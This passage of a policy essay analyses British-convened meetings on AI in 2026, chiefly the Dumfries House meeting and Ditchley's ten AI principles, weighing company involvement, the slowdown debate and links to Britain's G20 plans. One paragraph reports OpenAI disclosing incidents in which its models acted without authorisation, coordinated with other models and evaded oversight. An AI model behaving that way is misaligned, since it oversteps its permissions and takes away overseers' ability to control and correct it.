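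The public record therefore does not show that the April meeting changed the government's position. Officials may have left with a better understanding of how young people feel about chatbots, or with contacts they used later. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, spoke in Wilton Park's videos from the meeting, and hearing from the young advocates may have affected her. But she had left the post by the time Nandy made the September announcement, so any influence the meeting had through her may have ended by then. DSIT's consultation paper, *Growing up in the online world* (2026), is now labelled as coming from the previous, Starmer government.

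### Emerging economies, May 2026

Most of the decision-makers at the May 2026 meeting on AI in emerging economies were guests from other governments. The FCDO and Google were partners in the meeting, so Britain and Google were more likely to influence the guests than to be influenced by them.

Wilton Park's report lists four priority actions:

- a "trust playbook", with guidance on how governments can earn citizens' trust in their use of AI
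- a shared collection of successful and unsuccessful projects
- training for officials in AI governance, procurement and leadership, with help from universities and international bodies
- new ways to pay for AI infrastructure, such as sharing computing power between countries.

None of the four has a named owner, a budget or a deadline. All would help governments adopt AI, but none would clearly limit what a government could do with it. Participants had discussed tougher measures, including binding rules for high-risk uses and a requirement for public bodies to disclose where they use AI and how people can challenge its decisions. A forthcoming study discussed at the meeting gave some reason for such measures. It gave 135 countries an average score of 35 out of 100 for responsible AI, and found governance of AI in the public sector to be the weakest area.

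No recommendation singles out the British government. The main themes were not new to the FCDO, which had discussed many of them at its December 2024 meeting with Google on AI in Africa. The FCDO may have heard the same needs from a new group of countries. It may also have already settled on its message and wanted more governments to hear it.

The report came out only in September 2026 and does not show that any government, British or foreign, has adopted one of the proposals. The best place to look for signs that the meeting persuaded anyone is the guests' own countries. "Trust playbook" is a fairly unusual phrase, so if a ministry that sent someone to Wilton Park publishes one, the idea may have come from the meeting.

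### Defence and security

Outsiders have less evidence on defence, because Wilton Park's annual report entries on its meetings about military AI and weapons of mass destruction are too brief to compare with a later official text.

In *From Wilton Park to national doctrine*, Wilton Park makes the much bolder claim that one of its dialogues led to Britain's policy on offensive cyber operations, in which a state attacks or disrupts an adversary's computer systems. The article features Rob Black, who works for Wilton Park and helps to run RUSI's Cyber Effects Network, which promotes public debate on a subject that officials used to discuss only in secret. The example isn't about AI, but it shows how hard such claims are to check in security policy. Without the classified papers from before the dialogue, nobody can tell whether the dialogue changed the policy or gave the government a good occasion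 to start discussing it in public.

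## The Dumfries House meeting and its ten principles, 2026

King Charles III invited about 30 AI leaders to a meeting at Dumfries House in Ayrshire on 17 September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation facilitated the discussion. The guests included Kanishka Narayan, the minister who answered MPs' questions about Wilton Park's meeting on childhood. Eleven weeks later Ditchley published ten principles, so outsiders have a text by which to judge this meeting, which they lack for Wilton Park's meetings on defence.

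### The King as convenor

The guests included Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, according to ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026). In an interview that ABC News carried in December, Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI attributed the King's ability to attract such guests to the "cachet" of royalty and to Britain's position outside the race between the United States and China.

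Ditchley's director, James Arroyo, went further and said the gathering "would not have been possible" without the King. That is probably true of this mix of people in this place, but the companies also attend meetings called by governments that can regulate them, as they did at Bletchley in 2023. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that major AI laboratories agreed on a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House in the same month as the Dumfries House meeting. The King's contribution was probably to bring executives together with charities and academics who could not have summoned them.

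Before the meeting, The News International's *King Charles poses as 'neutral convenor' in AI leaders huddle in Scotland* (2026) presented the King as neutral. He may well be neutral between companies and political parties, but he had a view on AI. In his opening remarks he called its development "intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure" and asked whether people needed "sufficient means of control before it is all too late". A guest who thought the fears were overblown would have had to start by disagreeing with him. He then asked the guests to consider what fundamental principles should guide the technology.

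Some of the King's own thinking seems to have reached the final text. He has long promoted a philosophy he calls "harmony", a balance between modern society and nature. He told the guests in September that AI had to remain in the service of "humanity, community and the natural world", and one of the ten principles is that AI must serve human beings and the environment. According to D'Cruz, writing for the King's charity, the principles also recognise the importance of drawing on nature's wisdom. Public anger about data centres could explain the reference to the environment, but not the one to nature's wisdom. The similar wording is fairly good evidence that the King influenced the text, though not that the meeting influenced a government.

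Unlike an ordinary Ditchley conference, the meeting was partly on the record. Reporters quoted the King's opening remarks and the speech by Huang that followed. The drafting afterwards was confidential, so outsiders know what the two men said and have the final text, but know very little about how it was written.

### What Ditchley published

The Ditchley Foundation says in its announcement that the question in September was whether a set of principles "could be collectively championed". The Foundation facilitated further private discussions through the autumn. At the launch, the King acknowledged "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", LaCasse reports, but did not say what the participants had disagreed about.

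The launch took place at a Buckingham Palace reception on Friday 4 December, with Hassabis and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, among the guests. The Times called the principles the King's "Machina Carta", after Magna Carta, the 1215 charter that limited the power of English kings. The King said they could never be the final word on such a fast-moving subject, according to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), which lists all ten headlines. The headlines are shortened here, each with a question it leaves open.

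| | Principle | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI is an essential engine of progress | Whether delaying it therefore does harm |
| 2 | Prudence at the frontier is common sense | What a prudent developer does differently |
| 3 | AI must serve people and the environment | Which comes first when they conflict |
| 4 | Power carries responsibility and should be accountable | Accountable to whom |
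| 5 | Human accountability must hold where stakes are "ultimate" | Which decisions qualify |
| 6 | The principles cover the physical world as well as the digital | Whether that includes weapons |
| 7 | AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design | Who checks |
| 8 | People should share AI's benefits and burdens fairly | Which people, in which countries |
| 9 | AI can and should expand fulfilling work | What happens to those whose jobs disappear |
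| 10 | AI can and should widen the benefits of education | Who pays |

Each headline comes with more specific "practical implications". Thesis9, relying on a Politico report, describes three. When AI plays a part in the most important decisions, in fields such as health, justice, education and security, the people affected should be able to appeal to a human. Children and vulnerable adults need particular protection from manipulation by AI. Companies that build data centres without involving local communities, or that damage the environment, may be unable to sustain their projects.

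### Prudence, accountability and transparency

The principle "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" concerns the most capable models, whose abilities and dangers are least understood. According to ABC News, the guidelines also require developers to address "potential existential risks", which shows how large a danger the drafters had in mind. The principle is hard to object to, but a company that tests a new model for a week and one that stops training for a year could both claim to be prudent. To tell them apart, a critic would need to know what sign of danger should trigger extra care, how much evidence of safety is enough, and who decides.

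The scientists who met at Ditchley in 2023 had offered answers to all three, proposing red lines, a requirement to demonstrate safety, and regulators to judge it. Microsoft, which was involved in the Dumfries House talks, now offers answers too. Its paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published the same month as the principles, argues that governments should have to test the most advanced models before release, under a mandatory legal regime. It also calls for a serious discussion about placing the most dangerous capabilities off-limits. Microsoft's people contributed to the principles, so resistance to firm rules from every company in the talks cannot explain why the second headline is vague.

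The accountability principle is headed "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate". ABC News inaccurately reported it as a rule that humans must always be in control of AI because the "stakes are ultimate". Accountability means that someone answers for a decision, perhaps after the damage is done, while control means that someone can prevent or stop it. Naming a responsible executive would satisfy the published headline even if nobody at the company could switch the system off. The headline also applies only "where" the stakes are ultimate, which excludes many ordinary decisions.

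The right of appeal gives the principle some force in everyday cases. Suppose a hospital uses AI to decide which patients a surgeon sees first, and a patient thinks the ranking is wrong. An appeal to a human helps only if that person can see why the system ranked the patient as it did, has time to look at the case, and has the authority to change the result. Otherwise a tired clinician will approve the system's ranking. The hospital, not the company that built the model, would have to arrange all this. The most concrete known implication therefore applies mainly to hospitals, courts, schools and security services, although the publicity has been about technology companies.

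Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, gave a fuller version in Ditchley's announcement. He wants clear accountability at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning, and engineers who keep testing and monitoring systems and are equipped to step in when something goes wrong. That would extend accountability to developers and link it to control over the system. This is his reading of what the principles require, however, and others who welcomed them may think they require less.

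The seventh principle is that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design". "By design" presumably means that developers build these qualities in from the start rather than adding them after complaints. "Transparent" could mean, for example, that a chatbot must tell people it is a machine, that a system must record how it reached a decision, or that a company must publish its test results.

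The day before the September meeting, OpenAI reported six incidents of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, which included acting without authorisation, coordinating with other models and evading oversight. A model that evades oversight is not transparent by design, but OpenAI was being transparent as a company when it told the public. The report could therefore serve as evidence that OpenAI had met the principle or broken it, depending on whether the principle applies to companies or to their models.

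### What the companies did

Journalists have described the companies' part in the principles in at least four ways. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), says the guidelines were "developed with" the companies. Gibson's (2026) headline, *AI leaders get behind AI principles*, describes AI leaders as supporting the text. Faisal's (2026), *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, says the companies agreed to it. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls them signatories.

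| Account | Wording | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Foundation | Company participants "contributed" | Their people joined the talks |
| George Osborne of OpenAI, in Ditchley's announcement | "We welcome" | OpenAI approves of the text |
| The Straits Times | "developed with" | Joint work on the text |
| Gibson | "get behind" | Active support |
| Faisal | "agreed with" | Consent to the wording |
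| LaCasse | "sign on", "signatories" | A formal endorsement by name |

Ditchley's wording deserves the most weight because it ran the process and had good reason to announce any signatures. It says people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part, but reports no signature by any of these companies. Below his headline, Faisal also notes that the principles carry no list of signatories. On the public evidence, nobody signed, though people from the six companies contributed, OpenAI welcomed the result and Hassabis praised it.

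It is harder to tell whether the companies agreed, since someone can contribute to a text for two months and still dislike the final version. Ditchley writes that the principles rest on "a common understanding", but describes this only as the view that a better future depends on developing technology responsibly while humanity remains the author of its own story. In the announcement, Ditchley also does not return to the September question to report that the participants now collectively champion the ten principles. Some companies may have approved the wording in private, in which case Ditchley could ask their permission to say so.

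The word "signed" will matter the first time a company appears to break one of the principles. If a critic accuses the company of going back on something it signed, the company can easily reply that its employee only attended some confidential talks. Even Thesis9, which explains clearly that the principles are voluntary, writes of holding "the signatories" to them.

### Would the principles slow AI down?

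The biggest argument in the industry at the time of the meeting was whether to slow development of the most advanced models. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a grave warning about AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with an essay saying that the industry might need to slow down and proposing that companies and countries agree a coordinated plan to do so. Huang criticised the idea. He told the guests at Dumfries House that developing AI safely was up to each company, and that a company whose product was not safe enough should "hold it back and keep engineering".

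Both men want unsafe products held back, but they differ on whether that is enough. Huang's rule applies at release, and it works if each company can recognise an unsafe product and is willing to lose sales by delaying it. Amodei's proposal makes more sense if a model can do harm before release, or if a company that delays on its own loses its place to a less careful rival. Each also has a commercial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that fast development requires, while a coordinated slowdown would protect Anthropic from competitors that might otherwise overtake it.

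The ten headlines do not settle the argument between Huang and Amodei. Huang can cite the first, since delay holds back an "essential engine of human progress", and can fairly call his own rule prudent. Amodei can cite the second just as fairly. The fourth, on power and accountability, slightly favours Amodei, because companies that answer only to themselves are hard to call accountable, but Huang could reply that customers, courts and shareholders already hold Nvidia to account. The accountability principle does not decide it either, since a named human being could be responsible for going fast or going slowly.

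The December speeches did not close the gap. Osborne wrote that developers must ensure "safety sets the pace of progress". This does not commit them to slowing down, because a company confident in its safety work could still go as fast as it liked. Hassabis came closer to Amodei's position. He said the field needed time and space to get the science right and that this window was shrinking, but he did not propose a way to gain that time. He also said that safety and security research needed ten times the resources and talent.

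To settle the question that most divided the guests, the text would have to describe a danger sign and require developers who saw it to stop until somebody outside the company was satisfied. Nvidia and Anthropic would probably not both have welcomed that in 2026. The principles may only record what everyone could accept, which is normal for this kind of negotiation. But a company can follow all ten headlines without changing its plans on that question.

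### The case for the principles and the case against

Supporters can say that the public now has a standard to hold companies to. Thesis9 gives the example of a firm that welcomed the principles and later removed any route to a human appeal, or aimed manipulative designs at children. Campaigners could then compare the product with the text. This argument is good for the specific implications, because a journalist can find out, for example, whether a school lets a pupil appeal to a teacher against an AI system's decision. It is weak for most of the headlines, such as regarding AI as an engine of progress, because nobody could show that a company had failed to do so.

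The principles may also have given people a reason to keep talking. The King said in December that he hoped the relationships formed during the work would continue and lead to "more rapid and practical implementation". He also noted a "remarkable willingness to listen" among people who disagreed. Huang and Amodei's colleagues already have a reason to talk, since Anthropic needs chips and Nvidia sells them. The meeting is more likely to have mattered to the guests from charities, universities and philanthropy, who seldom spend weeks working with such companies on the wording of a text. None of these guests has yet said publicly what they gained from it.

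The most obvious criticism of the principles is that they are voluntary. They create no law or penalty, and no organisation checks whether companies follow them. Ditchley replies that it meant to frame values and limits against which people can judge their choices, not to prescribe a system of regulation. That is a fair description of its aim, but a voluntary text can still set deadlines. Under the American Joint Commitment, according to LaCasse, the White House expects developers to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. It is unclear what happens to a company that misses a deadline, but anyone will be able to see in February 2027 whether Anthropic has a compliance committee. The Dumfries House text has no comparable dates, and Ditchley could ask the companies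 to add some.

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who helped convene the 2023 dialogue at Ditchley, welcomed the principles but thinks they are not enough. In comments to the BBC that Thesis9 reports, he argued that companies can no longer behave as if these decisions were theirs alone. His evidence was the latest cyber-attacks and the fear that AI may before long weaken the encryption on which online data depends. He also pointed out that governments have been offering incentives to attract AI companies while those companies warn of the risks.

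Defenders of the principles could reply that shared values come before law, and that a government will find it easier to regulate companies that have already accepted that power should be accountable. Hassabis made a related point when he praised the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to human questions that were "in some ways more important". Russell's supporters may well see that as changing the subject. Microsoft asked for mandatory testing in the same month, and LaCasse reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both published new statements on regulation a few days earlier. So the talks do not appear to have replaced demands for law, at least at those three companies. There is no public evidence yet on whether they made any government less willing to legislate.

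People who object to new data centres have a different complaint, because they are among those who bear AI's burdens. The drafters acknowledged the local backlash, which many industry statements omit. According to Thesis9, they warned that projects without community engagement may not be sustainable "environmentally or politically". That warning advises companies about a risk to their projects, but it gives residents no right to refuse a data centre. A company can engage with a village at length and then build anyway.

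A more general worry is that companies helped to write, in private, a standard for judging themselves. Others took part in the talks too, and a text written without the companies would have been one they could ignore and might have misunderstood the technology. Constantin reports that Ditchley developed the text, which suggests that the charity did the drafting. Even so, outsiders cannot tell whether a company had a firmer version of the prudence principle removed. The King mentioned disagreement, so some proposals probably failed. Under its own rule, Ditchley could publish an unattributed list of the ideas that participants considered and dropped. It did something similar in 2023, when its director listed the questions a conference had not properly addressed.

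### Britain's G20 presidency

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in January 2027. On 30 November, four days before the launch at the palace, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted to use the presidency to reach a global agreement on AI, which leaders would ratify at their summit in Manchester in November 2027. "We are drawing that line in the sand today," he said, and insisted that humans had to stay in control of the technology, according to ABC News.

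The Dumfries House meeting may have influenced Burnham's announcement, but his plans could also have influenced the principles. In September, with Burnham's AI minister present, the King asked guests how to "build international cooperation and consensus" on safe AI. Burnham spoke ten weeks later. In the meantime, people from government contributed to the principles and may have brought the prime minister's plans into the drafting. A royal reception four days after a major announcement, with the prime minister among the guests, would have suited the government very well, whoever first suggested it.

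Burnham had many other reasons to act. Amodei's essay, Coxon's resignation and OpenAI's incident report were all public before the King spoke. The White House had its own agreement with the laboratories, and Pope Leo was among the prominent figures warning about AI. An incoming president of the G20 in late 2026 would probably have put AI on the agenda even without knowing about the Dumfries House meeting. "Humans must stay in control" is now such a common phrase that its appearance in both the King's speech and Burnham's evidence is almost no evidence of a link.

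Still, the meeting has a better chance of affecting an intergovernmental summit than the scientists' dialogue of 2023 had. Ditchley now calls that dialogue a "pre-discussion" for the Bletchley summit, but it came too late to shape the summit's objectives. The Dumfries House meeting came about fourteen months before the Manchester summit, and the principles appeared eleven months before it. Negotiators have hardly started. Arroyo says Ditchley will continue to support international efforts on AI with a range of partners, so it may well hold further meetings while officials are drafting.

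Burnham has said that waiting until November 2027 would be too slow, according to Thesis9, which cites Politico. The first signs of the principles' influence could therefore appear in papers for ministers' meetings during 2027. An endorsement of "human-centred" AI in those papers would be weak evidence of it. Much stronger evidence would be a right of appeal to a human being in health, justice, education and security, listed in that order, or an unusual phrase such as "prudence at the frontier". If the G20 instead agreed to align its members' testing of frontier models, the idea would more likely have come from people who had asked for exactly that, as Microsoft does in its December paper.

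A copied phrase would show that the principles had affected the wording of the agreement, but not that the meeting had led Burnham to seek one. The most useful document for settling that would be the government's list of G20 priorities from before 17 September. If a global agreement on AI was already on the list, the meeting was not the reason it was there. If it first appeared in October, in a note from Narayan's office about what he had heard in Scotland, Ditchley would have a much stronger claim to a part in the agreement than it has ever had to a part in Bletchley.
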